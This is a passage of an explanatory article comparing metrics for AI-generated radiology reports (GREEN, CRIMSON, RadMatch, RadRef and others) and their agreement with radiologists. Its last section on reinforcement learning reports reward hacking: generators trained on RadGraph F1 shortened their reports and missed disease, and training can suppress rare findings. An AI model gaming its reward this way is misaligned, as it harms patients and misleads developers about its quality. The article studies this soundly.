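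No one can recover the rare cases from the published counts. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the radiologists recorded how many errors of each type they found, but not why an error was significant. The six radiologists also disagreed a good deal. The average correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.41 to 0.45 for significant omissions, depending on which metric had chosen the candidates, and 0.21 to 0.30 for insignificant omissions.

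Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts can't establish that a metric is reliable. That is right, but the low agreement is less damaging than it sounds, because metrics face the average of six radiologists. If two raters correlate at *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

which for *r* = 0.43 and *k* = 6 gives 0.82. The averages are fairly dependable. They just measure the total number of errors, whatever the errors were.

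Newer test sets are not much larger. PhysioNet's *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* covers 100 examinations from IU X-ray, for which two radiologists marked errors in eight categories.

### When models write the candidates

ReXVal's candidates are fluent human reports that already resemble the reference. Report generators make different mistakes, including the template collapse described earlier, and the metrics agree much less closely with radiologists' error counts on generated reports.

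Xu and colleagues' test set has 208 examinations with three generated reports each. Across all 624 reports, the correlation (tau) between GREEN scores and radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.18, where a positive value means that reports with fewer errors scored higher. Tau was indistinguishable from zero for ROUGE, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and BLEU. It was −0.07 for CheXbert, whose scores were slightly higher for reports with more errors.

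CheXbert detects omissions better than that average suggests. When Xu and colleagues compared reports on the same examination and counted only significant omissions, CheXbert's tau was 0.50 and GREEN's was 0.25. For significant false findings, no metric was reliably better than chance. Although GREEN has the best overall correlation, a developer worried about missed findings might therefore do better with CheXbert, at least for abnormalities on CheXbert's list.

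Schwartz and colleagues also changed the standard of comparison, judging reports against the X-ray instead of a reference report. Two radiologists marked errors in 200 reports on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each X-ray had one report by a radiologist and one by a model (MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad), shown in random order. An omission was anything visible on the X-ray but missing from the report. A false finding was any claim that the image did not support, including a claim that something abnormal was normal.

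The table gives the percentage of pairs of generated reports that each metric ranked in the same order as the radiologist. Guessing would give 50%.

| Ranking by | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 47.4 | 62.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.2 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 65.7 |
| CheXbert F1 | 64.2 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
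| RadGraph F1 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 42.9 | 57.7 |
| GREEN | 61.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| RadRef | 64.1 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| The other reader | 65.6 | 62.7 | 71.0 | 57.5 |

Except for CRIMSON on false findings (about 76%), none of these metrics reliably beat chance for both readers on either kind of error. But the readers agreed with each other only 58% to 71% of the time, which limits how well any metric could do. With 100 reports and two readers, the study is too small to show which metric is best, but it does show that the high correlations on ReXVal don't carry over to generated reports.

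The same group tried a cruder check that needs no radiologist. They compared the scores of a report with no findings and one written by MAIRA-2. BERTScore was higher for the report with no findings on about 91% of X-rays, GREEN on 11% and BLEU-4 on 1%. A report with no findings can deserve the higher score if the other is full of false findings, but that is unlikely to be the case for 91% of X-rays.

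### Scoring a report against the image

Schwartz and colleagues propose RadRef, a metric that compares a report with the image rather than with a reference, so it might also reveal findings that both the radiologist and the program missed.

For each of 69 findings, a vision-language model answers two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. RadRef combines the answers into a probability *I*, and raises it if a second model often mentions the finding when describing the image. A language model then checks whether the report asserts the finding, denies it or doesn't mention it. The points for each finding are

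$$s=\begin{cases} I-\tfrac34 & \text{if the report asserts it,}\\ \tfrac14-I & \text{if the report denies it,}\\ 0 & \text{if the report does not mention it.}\end{cases}$$

For the first section's patient, who has a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, a report scores −0.45 on average if it asserts a pneumothorax, −0.05 if it denies one and 0 if it doesn't mention one. RadRef therefore removes the reward for an unjustified "no pneumothorax". It doesn't reward a warning either, because it penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally. The final score gives more weight to findings that bear on the reason for the examination, which are not always the most dangerous ones.

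On ReXVal, RadRef correctly ranked 70% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray by omissions, about the same as GREEN (69%) and well above RadGraph F1 (50%). In the reader study, RadRef also compared each generated report with the radiologist's own report on the same image, which reference-based metrics can't do. Its tau with the readers' omission counts was 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the two readers.

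These results depend on the model that processes the image. Tau on ReXVal was 0.35 with the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma and −0.10 with the 4-billion-parameter version. If the model confidently misses a rare finding, Schwartz and colleagues' formula rewards the report that denies the finding.

### Altering reports in known ways

Researchers can also test a metric without counting errors, by making one change of known importance to a correct report and seeing how far the score falls.

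Li and colleagues built 400 such pairs for *ReEvalMed*. A language model rewrote radiologists' reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, severity, size or negation, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the changes are serious, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 9 cm, and half are harmless, such as a breathing tube being 0.9 cm from a landmark instead of 1 cm. A good metric gives low scores to the serious changes and high scores to the harmless ones. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

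| Metric | Average after a serious error | Average after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Five of the seven metrics, including RaTEScore, which matches medical terms and allows for synonyms, score serious errors higher than harmless changes. CheXbert and GREEN rank the two correctly, but by margins too small to be useful. After serious errors in a size or distance, GREEN still averaged 84, ROUGE-L 96 and BERTScore 99.

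The design exaggerates the reversal because Li and colleagues left the rest of the report in place around serious errors, but often cut examples of harmless changes down to the changed words. A changed word lowers the score less in a long text, so BLEU's 37-point gap partly reflects length. The setup for serious errors is still realistic, since a report that misses or alters a finding usually contains many correct sentences.

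A smaller test used four reports, each rewritten at five levels of increasing severity, so scores should have fallen at each level. But on every metric, rewrites with one serious error in a few words scored higher than rewrites with several words changed and no clinical consequence. Scores rose again between rewrites with several serious errors and those with a short but flat contradiction. The scores mostly reflected how much of the text had changed.

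Sharma and colleagues ran similar tests on chest CT for *CTest-Metric*. Besides the rephrasing test described earlier, they had a language model insert one, two or many errors into radiologists' reports. An unaltered report scores 1 against itself, and the table shows how far the errors lowered that score.

| Metric | One error | Two errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
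| RadGraph F1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

BERTScore was the least sensitive, dropping by about 0.02. Rephrasing without changing the meaning lowered the four text-similarity metrics by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. A generator could therefore lose more points for its style than for a serious mistake. The inserted errors were mostly swapped sides and negations, and nobody independently checked that the language model had inserted them as instructed.

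Sharma and colleagues also asked experts to rate 175 generated reports on which the metrics disagreed most, 25 from each of seven generators. GREEN had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the ratings and RadGraph F1 had 0.53, while the text-similarity metrics were among the weaker ones, at 0.26 to 0.35. The sample can't show how the metrics compare on ordinary reports, where they mostly agree.

A CT test set on Hugging Face combines the two approaches. It has 100 scans of the chest or abdomen, each with three deliberately altered reports, and several radiologists marked the errors in every report.

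## Language-model judges that weight errors by clinical severity

The radiologists' error counts in ReXVal give a missed pneumothorax and a missed small nodule the same weight, as long as both are significant. A *language-model judge*, a language model instructed to compare or grade texts, can make finer distinctions. It lists the differences between the reference and the candidate and sorts them by how much they matter to the patient. A formula then turns the list into a score. Whether a constant report can still score well depends largely on that formula, including how it treats normal statements.

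### GREEN and the credit for normal statements

GREEN, which earlier sections compared with older metrics, is a judge of this kind. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a smaller open model on its answers so that hospitals could run the metric on private data. The model counts the findings on which the two reports match. It also counts errors, in the same six categories that the ReXVal radiologists used, and marks each error as clinically significant or not. With *M* matched findings and *E* significant errors,

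$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{M}{M+E},$$

and the score is 0 if nothing matches. Severity enters only as a yes or no, so every significant error costs the same.

On ReXVal, GREEN's Kendall's tau with the radiologists' total error counts was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for ROUGE-L. But a plain count of all the errors the same model found reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 Ostmeier and colleagues report for agreement among the radiologists. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.79 is unavoidable, because the radiologists counted only errors, while GREEN also gives credit for what a report gets right.

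Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether GREEN or the error count is closer to a radiologist's overall judgment by having two radiologists choose the better of two generated reports for each of 100 X-rays. When the radiologists agreed, GREEN ranked the same report higher 62% of the time, and the error count did so 57% of the time. The confidence interval for GREEN is 49% to 75%, so the test doesn't establish whether either is better than chance.

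The matched findings in a GREEN score can be normal ones. Suppose a radiologist reports eight normal findings and a pneumothorax, and a program's report includes the eight but omits the pneumothorax. The program's report scores 8/(8 + 1), or 0.89. A report that mentioned only the pneumothorax would score 1 if the judge classified the missing normal findings as insignificant, but 1/9, or 0.11, if it classified each one as a significant omission.

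*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the harsher case. The radiologist's report on a chest CT lists many normal findings, a significant amount of fluid around both lungs, and tiny kidney stones. A candidate that repeats the normal findings but denies the fluid scores 0.88. A short candidate that reports the fluid and calls the heart and main vessels normal scores 0.22. These scores are 7/8 and 2/9 after rounding, so the judge probably counted one significant error in the candidate that denied the fluid and seven in the one that reported it. Roschewitz and colleagues object that doctors generally take silence about a disease to mean that the radiologist didn't see it. They used F1 on CT-RATE's 18 labels instead.

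In a larger test, Corbière and colleagues scored a fixed template of normal findings alongside ten or eleven report generators on each of four CT collections. GREEN ranked the template first on three collections and fourth on the other. These rankings alone don't prove GREEN wrong, because their own metric, RadMatch, also ranked the template first on three collections, even though it gives no credit for routine normal statements.

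CT-RATE was the only dataset on which GREEN ranked the template higher than RadMatch did. GREEN ranked the template above two generators there, although RadMatch found fewer significant errors in their reports than in the template. The better of the two, NV-Reason-CT, conveyed 38% of the significant findings, compared with 12% for the template.

Normal sentences raise GREEN only if the reference contains them too. When Corbière and colleagues added five generic normal sentences to each ReXVal candidate, GREEN fell by 0.06 on average. Repeating the whole candidate raised the score by 0.08.

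### CRIMSON's weights for abnormal findings

CRIMSON, a metric from Baharoon and colleagues, gives no credit for repeating normal findings. GPT-5.2 lists only the abnormal findings in each report and weights each one, considering the patient's age and the reason for the examination when these are available.

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air under rising pressure) |
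| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Neither | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Worn spine, winding aorta |

The weight of an error depends on the patient. A calcified aorta is expected at age 75, so an error about it has a weight of 0, but it may be actionable at age 25.

If both reports contain a finding, the judge compares eight of its attributes, including side, severity, size and certainty. An error that could change the patient's treatment adds a penalty of 0.5, and a negligible one, such as describing a nodule in slightly different words, adds nothing. A size error is not negligible if it is more than 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or more than 4 mm for a larger nodule.

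Let $w_i$ be the weight of a matched finding and $e_i$ its total attribute penalty. Its credit is the weight, reduced in proportion to the penalty, and *C* adds up the credit for all matched findings:

$$C=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{w_i}{w_i+e_i}.$$

Let *W* be the total weight of the findings in the reference and *F* the total weight of the false findings in the candidate. Then

$$S=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C-F}{W} & \text{if } W>0,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } W=0 \text{ and } F=0,\\ -F & \text{if } W=0 \text{ and } F>0,\end{cases} \qquad \text{CRIMSON}=\begin{cases}S & \text{if } S\ge 0,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{F-C}{1+F-C} & \text{if } S<0.\end{cases}$$

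The last line keeps the score above −1 however many findings a program invents.

Take a patient with an urgent pneumothorax and a moderate pleural effusion, so that *W* is 1.5.

| Candidate report | C | F | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effusion only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax only, on the wrong side | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
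| Both findings and an invented nodule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| An invented nodule only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

GREEN would give the second and third reports the same score because each has one match and one significant error, while CRIMSON gives twice as much credit for the pneumothorax. On CRIMSON, a normal report scores 0 for any patient with an abnormality that matters. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because a radiologist typically starts from a normal template and adds the abnormalities. A negative score means the program's draft would probably take more work to correct than the template.

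The score for the pneumothorax on the wrong side is debatable. It is well above the score for a normal report because the draft still draws the radiologist's attention to a pneumothorax. That makes sense if a radiologist checks the image, but if a doctor acted on the draft alone, a chest drain on the wrong side could do more harm than a missed finding.

### How well CRIMSON agrees with radiologists

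Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON in three ways. On ReXVal, its tau with the radiologists' counts of significant errors ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across four groups of candidate reports, each chosen by a different metric. GREEN's ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 and was higher in two of the groups, so neither was clearly better on this test.

As with GREEN, counting the errors worked better than using the score. The number of errors CRIMSON found had a tau of 0.72 to 0.74, and weighting them by severity raised this to between 0.77 and 0.80. The weights probably help predict an unweighted count because the lowest weight is zero, which removes trivial errors that the radiologists would have called insignificant. If so, the gain is weak evidence of whether the other three weights are right.

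Baharoon and colleagues built the data for the other two tests themselves. *RadJudge* has 30 cases, three for each of ten difficulties, such as a paraphrase or a wrong measurement. A metric passes a case if it ranks the candidate reports in the order that three chest radiologists agreed on, or gives nearly equal scores to reports they considered equivalent. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN ten, CheXbert eight and ROUGE-L two.

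Several of the ten difficulties correspond to CRIMSON's own rules. Three cases test whether a metric ignores normal findings, and three test whether it adjusts for the patient's age and the reason for the examination, which a metric that compares only the two reports cannot do. CRIMSON's perfect result shows that it follows its rules and that three radiologists endorsed them in clear cases, but the result is weaker evidence of how well it scores ordinary reports.

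*RadPref* has 100 references with two candidates each, and three radiologists rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Baharoon and colleagues compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their metric scores. CRIMSON agreed best with the radiologists among the metrics they tested. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison, CRIMSON and RadMatch tied with a tau of 0.64.

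CRIMSON's advantage over GREEN mostly disappears when the two metrics are compared against error counts. Corbière and colleagues, who have a competing metric of their own, measured correlations (tau) with the number of significant errors in RadPref of 0.52 for CRIMSON and 0.51 for GREEN. On the 624 generated reports collected by Xu and colleagues, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.18. Overall ratings are arguably a fairer test of a severity-weighted score, because a radiologist who rates a report 2 out of 5 has already considered how serious its errors are.

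### Averaging over normal and abnormal patients

CRIMSON scores the constant report 0 for a patient with a relevant abnormality and 1 for a patient without one. The report's average score over a test set therefore equals the share of patients who are normal. If 80% are normal, it averages 0.80.

Compare it with an invented system that finds a good deal of disease. It averages 0.4 on abnormal patients, and in 20% of normal patients it reports one false actionable finding. Each of those false findings scores −0.5/1.5, or −0.33, so the system's average on normal patients is

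$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-0.33)=0.73.$$

Over the whole test set, it averages 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.67, which is lower than the constant report.

| | Normal patients | Abnormal patients | All, if 80% are normal | All, if 41.3% are normal | All, if 19.8% are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant report | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Invented system | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

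The ranking reverses when 60% of the patients are normal. The last two columns use real proportions. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that CheXbert labels 41.3% of MIMIC-CXR's training reports "No Finding", but only 19.8% of its test reports. CRIMSON would count somewhat more patients as normal, because it gives expected or benign findings no weight.

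These averages are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. They imply that an evaluator who uses CRIMSON should report separate averages for normal and abnormal patients. The average for normal patients reflects a system's false alarms, and the average for abnormal patients shows whether it finds anything.

Even with separate averages, a system can miss every case of a rare, dangerous finding and still score well. CRIMSON divides each patient's score by *W*, so a finding's weight matters only relative to the same patient's other findings. If one patient's only abnormality is a tension pneumothorax and another's is an extra rib in the neck, a normal report scores 0 for both. If 2% of abnormal patients have a pneumothorax, a system that misses every one but is otherwise perfect averages at least 0.98 on abnormal patients.

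Adding up *C*, *F* and *W* over all patients before dividing would avoid this. A missed pneumothorax would then carry four times the penalty of a missed extra rib, and the constant report would score 0 regardless of the share of normal patients.

### When CRIMSON rewards reporting a doubtful finding

CRIMSON weights findings by severity, but it discourages a program from reporting a dangerous abnormality when the program is unsure.

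Take a patient who is normal except for one possible abnormality of weight *w*, which is present with probability *p*. A report that includes it scores 1 if it is present and −*w*/(1 + *w*) if it isn't. A report that leaves it out scores 0 or 1. Including it gives the higher expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{w}{1+w}>1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{1+2w}{2+3w}.$$

Reporting a minor finding with a weight of 0.25 improves a program's expected score only when its confidence in the finding exceeds 55%. This threshold rises with severity, to 57% for an actionable finding and 60% for an urgent one.

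The first section's patient had a 30% chance of a pneumothorax. Reporting it as urgent gives an expected CRIMSON score of −0.05, and leaving it out gives 0.70. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the report should mention the pneumothorax at any probability above 9%. CRIMSON uses the same weight for missing a finding and for inventing it, so it can rank a pneumothorax above a nodule without favoring a false alarm over a miss. (A hedged "possible pneumothorax" might score better than a flat assertion, depending on how the judge grades its certainty.)

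The relative weight given to missed and invented findings can decide whether a report generator looks useful. Corbière and colleagues compared 41 combinations of CT report generator and collection against a normal template, first weighting the two errors equally and then giving invented findings less weight.

| Cost of an invented finding (a missed one costs 1) | Combinations that beat the template, out of 41 |
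|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 13 |

Even when a missed finding counts four times as much as an invented one, most combinations don't beat the template, so equal weighting alone doesn't explain the poor results of CT generators. But a developer who accepts that ratio would find 13 combinations useful, compared with two under equal weighting.

### Is a missing normal statement an error?

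Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings so that the score doesn't depend on a radiologist's style, since some radiologists write down more of them than others. Corbière and colleagues keep them because a normal finding can answer the question the doctor asked. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan to check for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. If the radiologist writes "no pulmonary embolism" and the program's report leaves it out, the report doesn't answer the doctor's question, but CRIMSON would not count this as an error.

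RadMatch first uses a language model to list the findings in each report separately, including normal ones. The model then matches findings about the same thing, so "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a contradictory pair. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade the differences. Every finding is classed as critical, urgent, notable or routine.

The severity level of a pertinent negative depends on the question it answers. In the example, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical. A negative that answers no question is routine, and leaving out a routine normal statement is not an error. Adding normal statements that the reference lacks does not change the score. The main score is the number of errors above the routine level.

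In one example from Corbière and colleagues, a candidate report wrongly states that a patient has no lung edema, includes a pneumonia the patient doesn't have, and omits the statement about embolism. RadMatch counts all three as significant errors, while CRIMSON's rules penalize only the first two.

Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that negative findings in reports reflect more than style. They took reports of patients for whom a condition was not marked positive or uncertain, and checked how often the report explicitly ruled it out.

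| Condition | Ruled out when the reason for the X-ray mentions it | Ruled out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Pneumonia | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| Edema | 23.4% | 8.0% |
| Fracture | 14.0% | 0.3% |

Radiologists are far more likely to rule out a condition when the doctor asked about it, which supports RadMatch's way of grading negatives. But even when the doctor asked about pneumothorax, more than half of the reports did not explicitly rule it out, perhaps because a general phrase such as "no acute cardiopulmonary process" covered it. Another radiologist might well have left out a negative that the reference report includes. This gives some support to Baharoon and colleagues too, since a metric that counts every such omission as critical will penalize some acceptable reports for serious errors.

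Nguyen and colleagues measure negatives separately. Their *Negative F1* compares the conditions that the two reports explicitly rule out, and they report it alongside the usual F1 for conditions that are present. Correct negatives can't make up for missed disease because the two scores are never averaged together. However, Negative F1 doesn't depend on the doctor's question, so ruling out a condition nobody asked about counts as much as ruling out the one the doctor asked about.

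### Asking what a report can answer

In *ReportQA*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead write nearly 100 questions from each reference report and have a language model answer them using only the candidate report. Some questions ask about findings in the reference, including their location, size and severity. Others ask about abnormalities the reference doesn't contain.

If *P* is the share of correct answers about findings in the reference, and *f* is the share of absent abnormalities that the candidate appears to report, then

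$$\text{QAScore}=\frac{2\,P\,N}{P+N}, \qquad N=e^{-\lambda f},$$

where λ sets how heavily false findings count. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so a normal report on a sick patient should score near zero even though its *N* is perfect. Shi and colleagues use the false-positive rate for *N*, not accuracy, because trivially correct answers about absent diseases would otherwise dominate it.

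On the 100 reports in RadEvalX, QAScore's tau with the total number of errors was 0.39, compared with 0.31 for GREEN. The difference is modest for a sample of that size.

QAScore has no severity weights, but findings described in more detail can affect the score more. When a candidate misses a finding, every question about that finding counts as wrong. Missing a nodule that the radiologist described by size, shape and location can therefore lower the score more than missing a pneumothorax mentioned in two words.

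### Who decides how serious an error is

A severity-weighted score must set how much each type of error counts relative to the others. CRIMSON gives an urgent finding a weight of 1 and an actionable finding a weight of 0.5. If a patient has a tension pneumothorax, which is urgent, and three actionable findings, the total weight is 2.5. A report that misses only the pneumothorax scores 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, which is higher than the 0.40 for a report that catches the pneumothorax and misses the other three.

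Baharoon and colleagues write that "missing a life-threatening abnormality should dominate the evaluation", but in this example it doesn't. If urgent findings had a weight of 10, the scores would be 0.13 and 0.87. Chest radiologists helped to define the severity levels, but setting their weights at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 is a separate value judgment, and different weights can reverse the ranking of two reports.

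RadMatch counts every error above the routine level as one. This is a cruder exchange rate because it treats all those errors as equal, so the report that misses the pneumothorax has one significant error and the other report has three. Corbière and colleagues also compute recall for critical and urgent findings alone. This separate figure needs no exchange rate, but someone still has to decide which findings are critical or urgent.

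Radiologists often disagree about how many significant errors a report contains. Ostmeier and colleagues found that the counts from an average pair of ReXVal radiologists differed by 0.83 errors per report, which is a lot when the average report has only 1.17.

Corbière and colleagues found similar disagreement on their CT test set, the deliberately altered reports described in the previous section. Two radiologists' counts of all errors agreed with a tau of 0.69, but agreement on significant errors was only 0.40. Every inserted error was meant to be significant, yet the radiologists considered just 29% of the errors they recorded significant. Agreement was much higher on RadPref, at 0.89 for all errors and 0.77 for significant ones.

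If radiologists disagree this much, no set of severity labels can match all of their judgments. An evaluator can still check whether a comparison between two systems gives the same result after a reasonable change in the labels or weights.

### Mistakes by the judge

The judge's own mistakes add to this uncertainty. Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's severity levels with those of three radiologists and found agreement of 75% to 82%. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, but moving a finding from urgent to actionable halves its weight. The comparison covers only errors that both CRIMSON and the radiologist had found, so it doesn't show how often the judge misses an error.

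Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed with only 75 of its 100 significant ratings. They downgraded 21 of the others to insignificant and rejected four. They also upgraded ten errors that RadMatch had rated insignificant. RadMatch was better at finding errors than at grading their severity. The radiologists saw its decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

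A judge can also give the same report different scores on different runs. Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON five times on each of three test sets. The score was the same every time for 62% of the reports in ReXVal but only 19% of their CT reports, and at least one report's score changed by a full point. The average scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.006. CRIMSON is therefore consistent enough to compare systems on a large test set, but its score for one patient's report is unreliable if it comes from a single run.

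Scores from different judges are not comparable even when the judges rank reports similarly. With seven language models as judges, RadMatch counted between 2.18 and 2.91 errors per CT report. With an eighth, the small MedGemma 1.5 4B, it counted 10.97, because that model often failed to match findings correctly. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a generator could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in report quality.

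Much of RadMatch's procedure is unnecessary for finding errors. Corbière and colleagues simply asked Gemma 4 31B, the model RadMatch uses as its judge, how many significant errors a report contained. Its tau was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on the significant errors in the CT reports, compared with 0.79 and 0.45 for RadMatch. But the simple count correlated just as closely with the radiologists' insignificant errors in the CT reports (0.46), while RadMatch's count of significant errors correlated with them only weakly (0.17). The model still counted trivial errors when asked for significant ones, and explicit rules about severity removed many of them.

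## Training report generators on the metric itself

Developers also use metrics to train report generators. They do this with *reinforcement learning*, which repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes several different reports on the same X-ray by sampling.
2. A program scores each report against the radiologist's. The score is called the *reward*.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
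4. It adjusts the generator to make the above-average reports more probable and the others less probable.

Most recent systems use a version called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, each report's *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If four reports score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, so training makes the generator more likely to produce the fourth report, whether or not it is correct.

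When a metric only ranks finished systems, its faults matter if one of the systems benefits from them. In training, the generator produces a huge number of reports, and each update shifts it towards those that score well. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight reports for each of about 154,000 prompts, or about 1.2 million in total. If the metric overrates a quirk found in one report in a thousand, the quirk hardly affects the average score, but training makes it more common.

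Training can also remove a rare finding more thoroughly than decoding does. Take an X-ray with a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, and a generator that reports one in a share *q* of its samples. With one point for each correct statement, the expected reward is

$$0.3\,q+0.7\,(1-q)=0.7-0.4\,q,$$

which is highest when *q* is zero. Greedy decoding hides the finding but leaves its probability at 30%, so a developer can still recover it. Training on this reward lowers the probability itself. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't save the finding if it is weak. With a weight of 0.1, the best *q* for a generator that started at 30% is about 0.8%.

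### Rewarding CIDEr or correct labels

*Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, the 2019 paper that several earlier baselines come from, is the first clear case of training on the metric itself. Its generator was trained first to predict the next word and then with CIDEr-D as the reward.

The paper warns that a generator could exploit such a reward. If the reference reads "no pleural effusion", the text "mild pleural effusion" shares two of its three words, so an overlap metric scores it higher than unrelated text or no text. The generator can therefore increase its reward by naming a disease, even if it is wrong about whether the disease is present.

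The paper therefore proposes a clinical reward based on the CheXpert label extractor. For each label *t*, let $a_t$ be the probability of disease implied by the generated report and $b_t$ the probability implied by the reference. A positive mention counts as 1, an uncertain one as 0.5, and a negative mention or none as 0. The reward is

$$r=\sum_t\big[a_t b_t+(1-a_t)(1-b_t)\big].$$

Without uncertain mentions, this gives one point for each label on which the reports agree. A third version of the generator was trained on both rewards, with the clinical reward multiplied by ten. The results below are for MIMIC-CXR.

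| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Label accuracy | Micro precision | Micro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 1.153 | 0.104 | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 |
| Clinical | 0.956 | 0.094 | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 |
| Both | 1.046 | 0.103 | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 |

The version trained on CIDEr alone had the highest language scores of any system in the comparison. Its label accuracy was not significantly higher than 0.828, the accuracy of calling every patient disease-free. Two older systems trained without this reward, SA&T and TieNet, reached 0.849 and 0.848.

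The clinical reward raised accuracy and precision but cut recall by more than a third. Micro F1, calculated from the table, fell from 0.39 to 0.33. The arithmetic in the first section predicts this result when a reward gives one point per correct label. The paper also attributes the result to the reward, and suggests training on a score that can favor recall. The version trained on both rewards had a precision of zero for five labels, including fracture and consolidation. Many of the zeros in the paper's results mean that a system never reported the finding.

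On IU X-ray, where disease is rarer, the clinical reward raised accuracy only from 0.916 to 0.917, while CIDEr fell from 1.490 to 0.707.

### When an overlap reward helps

Rewarding word overlap doesn't always make reports less accurate. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) used BLEU-4 as the only reward for a generator already trained with hints from a disease classifier. On MIMIC-CXR, reinforcement learning raised the generator's BLEU-4 from 0.118 to 0.143, recall from 0.431 to 0.455 and F1 from 0.474 to 0.506. The developers chose between versions partly by RadGraph F1, which may have helped.

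Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards on one generator. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. GLEU is an overlap metric similar to BLEU.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
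| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |

The damaging reward was RadGraph F1, a metric designed for medical content. Training on it shortened the reports by more than half and made them much worse at identifying disease, while RadGraph F1 barely rose. (The reward was a stricter version of the metric than the one in the table.) Gundersen and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

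Overlap rewards probably help because the generators' initial reports are far from matching the radiologists', which leaves many ways to improve the match, including getting more findings right. As an earlier section described, rewarding ROUGE-L made radiology summaries more accurate, apparently for a similar reason. GRPO also compares reports on the same X-ray, so credit for stock sentences cancels out when all the reports contain them, but not when one report mentions an uncertain abnormality and another denies it.

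### UniRG: similarity scores and error counts

Newer systems combine several metrics, so that a report has to do well on all of them. UniRG, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, developed at Microsoft Research, trained on more than 560,000 examinations from over 80 institutions. After ordinary next-word training, its first reward was

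$$0.370\,\text{BERTScore}+0.253\,\text{SembScore}+0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1},$$

where SembScore compares the CheXbert labels of the two reports. The paper lists BLEU among its targets as well, but this formula doesn't include it. In a second round, the developers added

$$0.5\times\frac{1}{E+1},$$

where *E* is the number of errors that a language-model judge, CheXprompt, finds in the report.

Each additional error reduces the second term by less than the one before. A missed pneumothorax lowers the reward by 0.25 points in an otherwise perfect report, but by only 0.025 in a report that already has three errors. For patients whose reports contain many errors, who are often the sickest, the reward therefore depends mostly on the three similarity scores.

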